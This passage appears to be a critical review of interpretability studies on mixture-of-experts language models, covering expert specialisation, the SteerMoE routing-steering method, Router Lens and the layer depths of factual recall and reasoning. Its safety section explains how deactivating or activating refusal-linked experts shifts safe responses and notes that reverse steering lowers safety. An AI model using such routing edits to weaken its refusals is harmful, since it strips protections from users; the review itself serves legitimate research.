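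Routing specialisation is calculated from the tokens an expert receives, and functional specialisation from the tokens it promotes according to the logit lens. The routing scores have the two peaks mentioned earlier, one in the early layers and a higher one in the middle, while the functional scores have the sharp late rise.

The low functional scores before that rise are hard to interpret because the lens works poorly on outputs from early layers, so Herbst and colleagues rely mainly on routing in those layers. The middle peak in routing means that middle-layer experts receive particularly distinct sets of tokens, which is further evidence against a sharp division by depth in OLMoE.

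Zhuo and colleagues' results suggest that early experts also do distinct work. Their method measures contributions without the vocabulary map. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found that 57% of patterns at layer 4 had exactly one expert responsible for at least a fifth of the contributions. The share was 62% at layer 30 and 57% at layer 46, so the work was divided about as sharply near the start of the model as near the end.

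### Broad subjects and narrow tasks

The number of groups helps to separate broad specialists from narrow ones. An expert on biology as a whole should stand out even with 10 groups, because it favours one large region of the vocabulary. An expert that promotes only closing brackets should stand out only with thousands, because a broad group mixes brackets with many other tokens. These are the scores for three OLMoE experts:

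| Expert | Routing score, 10 → 5,000 groups | Functional score, 10 → 5,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, expert 60: pieces of Asian and African names | 0.112 → 0.176 | 0.033 → 0.130 |
| Layer 14, expert 59: role-playing games | 0.028 → 0.102 | 0.106 → 0.417 |
| Layer 15, expert 17: closing brackets | 0.012 → 0.065 | 0.049 → 0.349 |

In late layers, the functional score with 5,000 groups is much higher than the score with 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that late experts mostly perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects.

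Some of that gap comes from the measure itself. Merging small groups into larger ones can hide differences between an expert and its layer but cannot create them, so nearly every expert will score higher with more groups. The widening of the gap with depth is better evidence. The scores also can't distinguish experts that specialise in a narrow subject from those that perform an operation. The role-playing expert, which handles a topic, and the bracket closer, which completes a structure, have similar profiles. Zhuo and colleagues add that a preset list of group counts can only show which of those counts fits best, not how finely the model divides the work.

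Zhuo and colleagues had a language model sort the 128 experts at layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is in the middle third of the network, by what they contributed. Of these, 28 fell under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning. Another 36 dealt with the form of the text, such as punctuation, languages, names and identifiers. The contributions of more than a quarter of the experts at this layer therefore look closer to vocabulary than to high-level behaviour.

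### How much a single expert accounts for

If one expert produced nearly all of a layer's output for each token, researchers could explain the layer by looking at that expert alone. Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues tested this in *MoE Lens* (2026) using DeepSeekMoE, which runs six routed experts and two shared ones for each token. At every layer, they compared the residual stream after adding the top expert's output with the stream after adding all six. The two vectors had very similar directions throughout, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.95 (1 means identical directions).

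This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because both vectors contain the same residual stream. Suppose the stream is (10, 0), one expert adds (0, 1) and the full mixture adds (0, −1). The two updates are opposites, yet the resulting vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A high value at some layer may just mean that the stream there is large compared with what the experts add.

A better test is to run the model with only the top routed expert. Chaudhari and colleagues found that this raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, by only about 5%. But this doesn't hold for every model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, tested factual recall by counting how often the right answer was among the model's top ten guesses. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the shared expert plus one routed expert reached 82%, against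 85% for the full model. OLMoE, which has no shared expert, fell from 83% to between 15% and 19% with one expert per layer.

### Where facts enter the prediction

Li and colleagues also asked which layers contribute most to a factual answer, such as the capital of a country. They scored each neuron by how much the log-probability of the correct token rose when they added the neuron's output to the stream. They describe the result as "mid-activation, late-amplification". In Qwen1.5-MoE, layers 1–13 supplied 6.1% of the total gain, layers 14–19 43.5%, and layers 20–24 50.4%. OLMoE's gains peaked at layer 12 of 16.

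Most of the measured contribution to the output comes from late layers. On average, it peaked about 83–85% of the way through all three mixture-of-experts models and 78–90% of the way through three dense ones, so the late peak probably has little to do with experts as such. The scoring method also applies the output matrix to the residual stream at every layer, which makes early contributions look small even when later layers depend on them.

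Li and colleagues tested some of the experts directly by blocking them. For capital cities in Qwen1.5-MoE, the five highest-ranked experts were all in layers 18–22. Blocking the top ten lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.71 to 0.40, where 1 means the right answer always comes first. For birthplaces, it fell only from 0.85 to 0.81. Late experts therefore matter for some facts, but we can't tell whether they matter more than early ones without a matching test on ten early experts.

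Knowledge in these models may also be too spread out for a short list of experts to capture. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) reports that removing the most important 1% of feed-forward neurons cut factual recall by about 35% in OLMoE and about 96% in a related dense model.

### What a "vocabulary specialist" does

The bracket closer in OLMoE's last layer shows why "vocabulary specialist" is an ambiguous label. Its routing scores are close to zero, so it is hardly specialised in the tokens it receives, but it is clearly a vocabulary expert in the tokens it promotes. Promoting those tokens completes formulas correctly, which depends on the structure of the preceding text. Switching the expert off would probably do more than make one symbol rarer, and could leave formulas broken.

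Expert 17 in layer 15 also does more than close brackets. Li and colleagues list it among the five most important OLMoE experts for naming a word's first letter, and also its last. The name expert in layer 9 has the reverse profile, with some of the highest routing scores in the model but low functional scores. OLMoE thus has an expert in the middle that specialises in input vocabulary and one at the end that specialises in output vocabulary.

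An expert that promotes the opening words of a refusal also helps produce the refusal, so a link to particular tokens is a poor reason to rule out late experts when choosing which layers to steer.

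## Finding the experts linked to a behaviour

Lists of the tokens an expert receives or promotes do not show whether it is involved in a behaviour such as refusing a request. To find experts linked to a behaviour, Fayyaz and colleagues ran pairs of contrasting texts through a model and looked for experts that were active more often in one kind of text than in the other. They presented this method, SteerMoE, at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

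### From paired texts to a ranking

To find experts linked to faithfulness, meaning that the model keeps to a supplied document, the researchers built pairs of texts from SQuAD, a dataset of short Wikipedia passages with questions about them. One text in each pair contains a passage and then a question, while the other contains only the question, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. They logged the selected experts at every layer but counted only those selected for the question tokens, which are the same in both texts.

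Let N₁ be the number of counted tokens in the texts with a passage, and A₁ the number of those that the router sends to a given expert. N₂ and A₂ are the same counts for the texts without one. The expert's risk difference is

Δ = A₁ / N₁ − A₂ / N₂

Suppose 1,000 question tokens pass through a layer with four experts, two of which run for each token.

| Expert | Tokens with the document | Tokens without it | Risk difference |
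|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 90 | +0.13 |
| 2 | 830 | 830 | 0 |
| 3 | 350 | 340 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 600 | 740 | −0.14 |

Expert 1 runs on 22% of tokens when the document is present and 9% when it's absent, so SteerMoE links it to using the document. Expert 4 shows the opposite pattern, which links it to answering from memory. Every token uses the same number of experts, so the differences within a layer always add up to zero.

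SteerMoE then ranks the experts from all layers together by the size of their risk difference. To make a model more faithful, it activates the experts with the most positive values, deactivates those with the most negative values, or does both. The ranking doesn't determine how many experts to alter, so Fayyaz and colleagues recommend trying several numbers and checking both task performance and the fluency of the output. If they chose the numbers using the same benchmarks they report, the reported gains will be somewhat inflated.

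Risk difference tends to give higher scores to experts that run often. An expert whose use rises from 1% to 5% of tokens scores 0.04, while one whose use rises from 40% to 50% scores 0.10, even though the first expert's use grew fivefold. Fayyaz and colleagues accept this because ratios are unstable for rarely used experts, where a handful of tokens can produce a huge value. They compared risk difference with the log-odds ratio, which measures relative change, on a faithfulness benchmark with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Deactivating the top 500 experts by risk difference raised accuracy from 81% to 97%, while deactivating the top 500 by log-odds ratio raised it only to 82%.

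That is a good reason to use risk difference for steering, but it is less clearly the right score for comparing layers. Whatever the behaviour, a layer that sends most of its tokens to a few experts has more room for large differences than one that spreads them evenly.

### Adjusting the router's scores

SteerMoE changes a model's routing while it runs and leaves its weights alone. It first converts the router's scores into log-probabilities, sᵢ = log pᵢ, because raw scores can have different ranges in different layers. It then sets each activated expert's score slightly above the highest score in the layer, and each deactivated expert's score slightly below the lowest:

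activated: s = s_max + ε

deactivated: s = s_min − ε

The margin ε is a small number such as 0.01. The rest of the routing step then runs as usual.

The toy layer from the first worked example had router scores of 0.5, 2.0, −1.0 and 1.0. Suppose SteerMoE activates expert 1 and deactivates expert 4.

| Expert | Log-probability before | After | Probability before | After | Weight before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
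| 1 | −2.00 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.48 | – | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −3.50 | −3.50 | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | – |
| 4 | −1.50 | −3.51 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.27 | – |

Fayyaz and colleagues describe this as soft steering because the activated expert doesn't replace all the others. The change is still large for this token, because Expert 1 didn't run before and now supplies half of the mixture.

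The adjustment also applies to every token, including those unrelated to the behaviour. This is the main reason Fayyaz and colleagues prefer deactivation, which lets the router choose among the remaining experts. As they adjusted more experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, fluency dropped much sooner with activation than with deactivation.

### Results on faithfulness

Fayyaz and colleagues tested six models on eleven benchmarks. Five measure faithfulness, four measure responses to harmful requests, and two are controls. Three of the faithfulness tests come from a suite called FaithEval:

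- In Counterfactual, the document contains altered facts, and the model should answer from the document anyway.
- In Unanswerable, the sentence with the answer is missing, and the model should reply that the question is unanswerable.
- In Inconsistent, several documents disagree, and the model should point this out.

CF-TriviaQA and MQuAKE also use altered facts. The control, MCTest, has ordinary multiple-choice questions about a text. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after steering.

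| Model | Inconsistent | Unanswerable | Counterfactual | CF-TriviaQA | MQuAKE | MCTest (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28 → 45 | 47 → 59 | 52 → 57 | 81 → 85 | 81 → 97 | 95 → 95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74 → 88 | 37 → 43 | 35 → 42 | 52 → 64 | 83 → 97 | 95 → 98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78 → 80 | 28 → 24 | 42 → 51 | 64 → 72 | 75 → 91 | 96 → 92 |
| OLMoE | 40 → 45 | 26 → 38 | 68 → 70 | 82 → 82 | 97 → 94 | 84 → 83 |
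| Phi-3.5-MoE | 21 → 19 | 29 → 39 | 56 → 64 | 78 → 82 | 39 → 60 | 98 → 95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52 → 55 | 49 → 28 | 64 → 68 | 71 → 79 | 47 → 74 | 95 → 88 |

Accuracy rose in 25 of the 30 faithfulness comparisons, by up to 27 points. It stayed the same in one and fell in four. Three of the falls were small, but Mixtral lost 21 points on Unanswerable, plausibly because the SQuAD passages used to rank the experts always contained the answer. Experts found this way may help a model extract an answer from a document without helping it detect when the answer is missing.

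The control scores changed by at most four points in five of the models, so steering did little damage to their ordinary question answering. Mixtral's score dropped by seven points. It was also the most heavily altered model, with 10 experts activated and 100 deactivated, or 43% of its 256 experts. Because the intervention changed so many experts, Mixtral's results are a weak guide to where faithfulness experts are.

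### Results on harmful requests

For safety, each pair contains the same harmful request with two replies, a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" and a harmful answer from the BeaverTails dataset. Fayyaz and colleagues counted the reply's tokens and used a separate classifier to judge whether the steered models' own responses were safe.

Four of the six models had little room to improve, because at least 93% of their responses were already safe on every benchmark. The evidence for safer behaviour therefore comes mostly from Mixtral and from one benchmark for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

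| Model and benchmark | Safe responses before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, StrongREJECT with a role-play prompt | 7% | 27% |
| Mixtral, StrongREJECT with a role-play prompt | 12% | 17% |
| Mixtral, TDC2023 | 74% | 77% |
| Mixtral, MaliciousInstruct | 66% | 80% |
| Mixtral, AdvBench | 82% | 86% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B had the largest gain, at 20 points, but with 60 prompts that is about 12 more safe responses. None of the models began to refuse harmless requests, even ones with alarming verbs, such as how to "capture precious moments". These changes required activating only 5 to 20 experts per model.

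Steering in the reverse direction lowers safety. The effect depends on which experts the method selects. In GPT-OSS-120B, altering 100 random experts, or the 100 lowest-ranked ones, did not change the share of safe responses. This comparison was missing from the first version that Fayyaz and colleagues posted in September 2025, and it makes the case for the ranking considerably stronger. But the random experts could come from any layer. A random set with the same number of experts in each layer as the selected set would have shown whether the particular experts matter or just their depth.

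### Where the high-ranking experts sit

The claim about the middle layers is based on a count by Fayyaz and colleagues, who took the 20% of each model's experts with the strongest differences and plotted how many were in each layer. According to the caption, the stronger differences are in the middle layers. They don't define the middle or say what share of these experts it contains.

The scales of the plots give a rough idea of how strong the clustering is. If depth made no difference, about 20% of the experts in every layer would be in the top group. The table compares that number with the highest labelled mark on each plot's vertical axis. Plotting software normally ends an axis just beyond the data, so the layer with the most top-group experts should have about as many as that mark shows, or somewhat more.

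| Model | Experts per layer | High-ranking experts per layer if evenly spread | Highest axis mark, faithfulness | Highest axis mark, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 6.4 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 128 | 25.6 | 40 | 30 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 25.6 | 40 | 30 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 3.2 | 10 | 5 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 12.8 | 15 | 20 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 4 |

In GPT-OSS-20B, the experts linked to faithfulness cluster fairly strongly. Nearly half of the experts in the layer with the most top-group experts belong to that group. A separate plot of the risk difference for every expert in this model has a colour scale that extends to about 0.2 in either direction for faithfulness, but to 0.6 for experts linked to refusals.

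In GPT-OSS-120B, high-ranking experts are also more common in some layers, but the pattern is weaker. The axes start above 10 for both behaviours, so even the layer with the fewest high-ranking experts probably has more than ten. The same is true of Qwen3-30B-A3B for safety.

OLMoE's faithfulness experts are spread the most evenly across layers. The average layer has 12.8 of them and the fullest probably has fewer than 20, so a search limited to the middle third of the layers would miss many. Safety experts are somewhat more clustered.

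Phi-3.5-MoE and Mixtral have the steepest peaks relative to an even spread, and some of their layers have no high-ranking experts. However, they have only 16 and 8 experts per layer, so one or two experts can change a layer's count a lot. Sampling noise in the rankings also makes the counts less reliable.

The plots also count far more experts than SteerMoE usually alters. The top 20% of experts in GPT-OSS-120B is about 920, but Fayyaz and colleagues altered 105 for faithfulness and five for safer responses. The plots therefore don't show whether any of those five are in the middle layers. A count of the altered experts by layer would be more useful to anyone choosing where to intervene.

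Since no test restricted steering to particular layers, the claim about depth depends on these plots alone.

Which layers stand out can also depend on the score used. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) compared ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. Counts of expert use were most uneven around layers 8–15 of Mixtral's 32. Gradients, which measure how much a small change to an expert's router weights would affect the model's prediction error, were largest in the final layers.

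Neither result shows where in the model harmfulness has an effect, because both describe how concentrated the scores are within a group of prompts, and the two groups had similar profiles. When Siddiky compared the groups directly, most experts were about equally important to both. The study is small, but it shows why anyone who says that "important" experts are in the middle layers needs to specify the score.

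### Same words, different words

The faithfulness and safety plots both have a cluster in the middle layers, but the faithfulness cluster is better evidence because of how Fayyaz and colleagues built the pairs.

The counted words are identical in both members of each faithfulness pair. A router that depended only on the current token would send "developer" to the same experts whether or not a passage came before the question, so every expert in that layer would have a risk difference of zero. Input vocabulary therefore can't produce the middle cluster. A low count in the early layers would also make sense if routers there depend mostly on the current token.

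Adding the passage also moves the question to a later position, introduces the topic, and often supplies some of the question's words. It makes the next word of the question easier to predict too, which could affect late routers that follow the predicted token. The pairs therefore show where earlier text changes the routing for any of these reasons, not only where the model decides to trust a document. An irrelevant passage of the same length would help to separate the two, but Fayyaz and colleagues did not include one. The steering results partly make up for this, because if the high-ranking experts only responded to position, altering them would be unlikely to make models follow documents that contradict what they learned in training more often.

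The safety pairs differ in the words counted as well as in behaviour. Fayyaz and colleagues used twelve stock refusals, seven of which contain "can't" or "cannot". "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." is about twelve tokens long. Suppose an expert responds only to vocabulary and runs on "sorry", both pieces of "can't", and "assist", which are four of the twelve tokens, or 33%. If the same words made up 1% of the harmful answers, the expert's risk difference would be +0.32, and SteerMoE would rank it as a strong safety expert.

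Fayyaz and colleagues report that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the token "Sorry" activates 45 of the 50 experts most strongly linked to safe replies, while random routing would activate about three. They take this as a sign that the experts are interpretable, since experts linked to safe replies activate on words typical of such replies. But a set of experts that only handled the vocabulary of apologies would produce the same result.

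The replies differ in more than wording, since the refusals are a single sentence while the harmful answers discuss the subject of the request. An expert that activates on chemical terms could therefore score as "unsafe", even though it would also activate on a school chemistry textbook. The models didn't write either reply, so the logs record how they process refusals and harmful answers rather than how they choose between them. Fayyaz and colleagues reply that supplied answers are necessary because aligned models rarely produce harmful text. This is a fair practical reason, but the confound remains.

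If the claim about vocabulary is correct, the confound should work against a cluster in the middle, because routers at the ends of the model would respond strongly to the different words and many high-ranking experts would be found there. The middle cluster could mean that the signal from the behaviour is strong enough to outweigh this effect. It could also mean that middle layers sort words at least as sharply as the ends do, which is quite possible given OLMoE's mid-depth experts for weekdays and relatives. The safety counts fit both explanations, but the first supports the proposed division by depth and the second undermines it.

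A better safety test would hold the words fixed, as the faithfulness test does. "I'm sorry, but I can't" can begin a refusal of a harmful request or a polite reply to a dinner invitation. Counting how often each expert runs on only those shared tokens would remove most of the difference in vocabulary. Experts that still ran at different rates in the two contexts would be much stronger candidates for a role in refusal.

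### Another search for faithfulness experts

Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, looked for the same kind of expert in a different way. They argue that load balancing makes the usual counts of expert use a poor guide. This objection is weaker against risk difference, which compares how often the same expert is used in two sets of texts. But if load balancing keeps a router from ever choosing a useful expert, neither the counts nor their difference will reveal that expert.

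Their method, Router Lens, first retrains only the routers on questions that require a document. All the experts and attention layers stay as they were. The experts that the new routers select most often are then the candidates. On NQ-Swap, a benchmark in which the document gives a substituted answer, the share of exactly correct answers rose as follows:

| Model | Original routers | Retrained routers |
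|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 28.1% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27.4% | 82.2% |
| MiniCPM-MoE-8x2B | 42.8% | 71.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 16.3% | 64.1% |

These models evidently already had experts that could use the document better than the original routing allowed. Some of the gain probably comes from learning the expected answer format. On SQuAD, for instance, the original OLMoE's answers matched exactly only 26.6% of the time but scored 49.4 on a measure that gives partial credit when some of the words match.

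To check that the candidate experts mattered, Bai and colleagues blocked them in the retrained models. Exact matches on NQ-Swap fell by 73.2% in OLMoE and 44.2% in MiniCPM. Blocking an equal number of experts favoured by the original routers reduced exact matches less.

The experts linked to using a document also seem to vary by task. Each dataset produced its own recognisable pattern of expert use, but routers retrained on one dataset still improved results on the others. A ranking based only on SQuAD may therefore miss experts that matter for other kinds of documents, which is another possible reason for the mixed results on Unanswerable.

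Bai and colleagues selected the same number of experts in every layer, so their results can't directly confirm the middle cluster. They also measured how much the last token attends to the document at each depth. After retraining, this attention rose in both the middle and the deep layers of OLMoE and MiniCPM, and the probability of the correct answer rose substantially in the deep layers. They suggest that the models first scan the whole document and then focus on the answer. In one OLMoE example, attention to the document and to the answer had increased by layer 6 of 16 and was even stronger at layer 12.

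Bai and colleagues changed only the routers, and attention comes before the experts within a layer. The increase in attention at layer 6 must therefore come from different choices of experts in layers 0–5, nearly all of which are in the first third of the model. Most of the change could have come from the last of these layers. Retraining only the routers in the middle third would show whether the earlier ones are needed.

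## Comparing the depth at which different behaviours and meanings appear

In several models, the experts linked to safety and to document use cluster at least loosely in the middle layers. If that holds for high-level behaviour in general, as Fayyaz and colleagues suggest, other functions should appear at similar depths. Researchers looking for word meanings, reasoning steps, user preferences and facts in mixture-of-experts models have singled out layers ranging from about a quarter of the way through a model to its last few layers.

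### Word meanings

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested whether routing changes when the same word is used with a different meaning. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others, as when a person carries camping gear but sound carries over water. For each sentence, they asked the model to define the word in context, then compared the experts that each layer selected.

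The six models have different numbers of experts, so they corrected the overlap for chance:

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Here o is the number of experts that both selections share, k is the number selected and N is the number available. DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 routed experts, so two random selections share 0.25 experts on average. Two selections that share six experts score (6 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25) = 0.74. Mixtral selects 2 of 8 experts, so two random selections share 0.5 on average, and two selections that share one expert score 0.33.

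Overlap averaged over all layers was higher for same-meaning pairs in all six models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two sizes of Mixtral, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. In a second test, only the word changed and the rest of the sentence stayed the same. Replacing "glorious" with "splendid" altered the routing less than replacing it with "notable", and this pattern also held in all six models.

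The gap in expert overlap between same and different meanings was generally largest in the middle layers and smaller towards both ends, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. The Llama models were much noisier. They use only one routed expert per token, so two selections either match completely or not at all. Olson and colleagues logged every layer rather than choosing one in advance, and read the pattern from the plots without naming a peak or testing the difference between depths statistically.

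This is some of the most direct evidence that routing depends more on meaning in a model's middle layers, because the first test holds the word fixed. But the effect is small, since the scale for the average gap ends at about 0.06. The scale for Mixtral's overlap in the first test starts at about 0.7, so most of a word's routing stays the same when its meaning changes, although the prompts' shared wording also raises the overlap. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't alter the routing to see whether a model would then misread the word.

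### Steps of reasoning

*Routes of Reasoning*, which Fayyaz co-wrote, looks for experts linked to what a model is doing at each point in a problem. It analyses 1,980 reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before its answer) from Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 330 from each of six datasets. Two of the datasets cover mathematics, and the other four cover code, science, general knowledge and common sense. GPT-5.5 labelled each sentence or clause as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. Planning proposes what to do next, reflection checks earlier work, and conclusion states a result or finishes part of the problem.

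For each expert, the researchers calculated a risk difference, which is its rate of use during one behaviour minus its rate of use across the whole dataset. This gives each behaviour a profile of 128 numbers, one per expert, for each layer and dataset. If a layer's experts respond to planning regardless of subject, its planning profiles for mathematics and code should be similar. At layer 12, profiles of the same behaviour in different datasets had a correlation of 0.729, compared with −0.107 for profiles of different behaviours.

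The ten highest-scoring experts also recurred across datasets. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of experts two sets share by the number that appear in either, averaged 0.511, or about seven shared experts out of ten. Shuffling the labels within each trace lowered the index to 0.202, or between three and four shared experts. Even that is high, since two random sets of ten out of 128 would usually share at most one. This may be because the rates of heavily used experts fluctuate more, which can put them in the top ten by chance. The overlap with the real labels is still much higher, and for planning, reflection and conclusion, six of the top ten experts were the same in all six datasets.

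The choice of layer 12 is less secure. The researchers picked it because the gap between the two correlations was largest there, but layers 24 and 36 nearly tied with it, and they call it "a best-observed summary rather than a validated choice". In a separate test, a simple classifier that guessed the behaviour from one token's router scores also worked best at layer 12. But they report the transfer between datasets at layer 36, where they used the top ten experts from one dataset to rank sentences from another. A sentence with the behaviour ranked above one without it 77% of the time (86% for reflection and 63% for execution), compared with 50% by chance. Information about the reasoning step is therefore available from about a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model.

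Wording explains much of the signal, but not all. A classifier that used only the input embeddings scored 0.624 on whole sentences, compared with 0.709 for one that used router scores. Dropping the first five tokens of each sentence, which removes openings such as "Wait", lowered the 77% figure only to 73%. All the labels come from a single language model, and the researchers did not compare them with human judgements.

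In a causal test, suppressing experts linked to planning shortened the output in all sixteen combinations of four models and four benchmarks, by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Suppressing random sets of the same size lengthened the output in fourteen of the sixteen. The selected experts clearly affect output length, but this result doesn't show at what depth the effect arises. One of the edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B suppressed 200 experts, more than any one layer contains, so it covered more than one layer.

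The edits also didn't remove the behaviour that the experts were linked to. The models still planned, but their plans changed. The researchers restarted traces from Qwen3.6, a newer model, at 314 points after it had reached an answer. With normal routing, its next plan opened a new line of checking in 23 cases and wrapped up in 23. With the planning experts suppressed, it opened a new line in 11 cases and wrapped up in 68. Suppressing reflection experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made traces 5% longer, even though reflection is the step where the model expresses doubts. An expert that runs during a behaviour therefore doesn't necessarily control how much of that behaviour occurs.

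Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, had earlier searched for experts tied to the start of reasoning. They scored how exclusively each expert ran on the marker that opens a model's reasoning, then subtracted its scores for the closing marker and for the word "Alternatively". The top two experts were in layers 39 and 29 of DeepSeek-R1, which has 61 layers, and in layers 70 and 23 of Qwen3-235B, which has 94. The full ranking was scattered across layers. The top five experts for each of four subjects in DeepSeek-R1 came from layers 7 to 43.

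Multiplying the router weights of the top two experts by 64 raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 63.3% to 73.3%. This is causal evidence, but the gain is three more problems out of thirty, and again the test did not compare depths. The method also does not fully separate behaviour from vocabulary, because an expert with a perfect score would receive every occurrence of the opening marker and so would have a vocabulary specialisation of 100% for that token.

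### User preferences

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, studied how models adapt to stated preferences, such as a formal tone or an audience of beginners. They trained OLMoE, Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B on examples that begin with a description of the preferences, first adjusting the routers and then the experts that the adjusted routers used most. They then compared each trained model with its original at one layer (6 in OLMoE, 15 in Mixtral and 25 in Qwen3-30B-A3B).

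All three layers are close to halfway, but this gives little support to the proposed pattern because the selection rule made it almost certain. Islam and colleagues considered only middle layers, citing earlier work that found the most informative representations there. Among these, they chose the one with the largest routing divergence between the trained and original models, provided that its router also chose experts confidently. They acknowledge that personalisation features may also arise at other layers.

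A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one shared set of patterns, was trained at the chosen layer. Between 111 and 157 patterns per model belonged almost entirely to the trained version. Each pattern has a list of the experts that ran more often on the tokens where it was active. One pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to words about the reader's expertise, such as "familiarity" and "advanced", and expert 101 receives 52% of those tokens. In this model and OLMoE, over 80% of the patterns respond mainly to the description of the preferences, so they seem to track what the user asked for more than the style of the answer.

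Two causal tests support a role for the patterns and the experts in the trained model's predictions. In the first, Islam and colleagues replaced the trained model's internal vector with the original model's vector plus the patterns. This recovered more of the trained model's predictions than adding random patterns. In the second, they raised the router scores of the listed experts in the original model by two standard deviations, which moved its predictions closer to the trained model's than boosting random experts. Neither test compared the chosen layer with others. The second also can't establish the introduction's claim that the experts are necessary, because that would require removing them. Islam and colleagues describe the lists of experts as correlational.

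### Factual recall

Of these studies, *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) has the best procedure for choosing a layer, because it intervenes on each one in turn. The researchers gave a model the start of a factual sentence, such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", and measured how far the score of the true next word, "Virginia", exceeded that of a false one, "Milan". Adding random noise to the subject's embeddings reduced this difference. They then repeated the noisy run, replacing one layer's combined expert output at the last token with its output from the clean run.

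The layer's rescue score is the increase in the true word's lead after the replacement. If the true word leads by 1.0 with noise and by 1.9 after the replacement, the rescue score is 0.9. Lu and colleagues chose the best layer on 128 facts per model and tested it on another 128, which guards against choosing a layer that scored well only by chance.

In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 of 48 was best and scored 0.901 on the new facts. The runner-up, layer 42, scored 0.592, so the peak is fairly sharp. In Mixtral, layer 19 of 32 was chosen and scored 0.457 on the new facts, but layer 21 did slightly better at 0.496. The paper therefore describes a broad band of layers in Mixtral instead of one location.

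They also restored the contribution of one expert at a time. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 69 of layer 44 had a rescue score of 0.463, about half the effect of the whole layer and 0.400 more than other active experts in that layer. The method selected the same expert in all 25 reruns with different data splits and thresholds. In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse on average than the other active expert, although the pair the router chose beat other pairs by 0.303. A layer can therefore matter for a function even when no single expert in it stands out as a target.

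This is causal evidence about depth, but the method favours late layers. It restores only the update at the last token, and noise in the subject affects that token only as attention carries information to it. The method does not measure any work that early experts do on the subject's own tokens.

The choice of method can also move the peak within the same model. When Li and colleagues scored direct contributions to the answer, Mixtral's peak was on average 83% of the way through the model, but Lu and colleagues identified layers at 63% and 69%. Direct scores miss effects that pass through later layers, which probably explains much of the difference. Some of it could come from the choice of facts.

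### The results on one scale

The table gives each peak as a relative depth, with the first layer counted as 1. In a 48-layer model numbered from zero, layer 12 is therefore the thirteenth layer, at a depth of 27%. Some studies don't state where their numbering starts, so an entry could be off by one layer.

| Function | Model | Layers | Method | Peak layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
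| Word meaning | Six models, clearest in DeepSeek-R1 | 61 in DeepSeek-R1 | Expert overlap for same and different meanings | Middle, no single layer given | – |
| Reasoning steps | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | Agreement of expert profiles across datasets | 12 (24 and 36 nearly tied) | 27% (52%, 77%) |
| Start of reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | 61 | Co-occurrence with a marker | 39, 29 | 66%, 49% |
| Start of reasoning | Qwen3-235B | 94 | Co-occurrence with a marker | 70, 23 | 76%, 26% |
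| User preferences | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | Largest routing change, middle layers only | 25 | 54% |
| User preferences | Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | Largest routing change, middle layers only | 15 | 50% |
| User preferences | OLMoE | 16 | Largest routing change, middle layers only | 6 | 44% |
| Factual recall | Qwen3-30B-A3B, base version | 48 | Restoring a layer's output | 44 | 94% |
| Factual recall | Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | Restoring a layer's output | 19, 21 | 63%, 69% |
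| Factual recall | Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | Direct contribution to the answer | 20.4 (average) | 85% |
| Factual recall | OLMoE | 16 | Direct contribution to the answer | 13.5 (average) | 85% |
| Factual recall | Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | Direct contribution to the answer | 26.7 (average) | 83% |

The peaks range from 26% to 94% of model depth. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a search limited to the middle third (layers 16 to 31) would miss the best layer for reasoning steps (layer 12) and the best layer for facts, which is close to the end. It would still find plenty of information about reasoning steps, because layer 24 does nearly as well as layer 12. When choosing layers, how far a function extends matters at least as much as where it peaks, but most of these studies report only the peak.

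Researchers also use "middle" loosely. Li and colleagues describe layers 18–20 of Qwen1.5-MoE as "early to mid-layers", although these are at least three quarters of the way through the model's 24 layers. Results reported for the middle layers in two papers may therefore come from different parts of a model.

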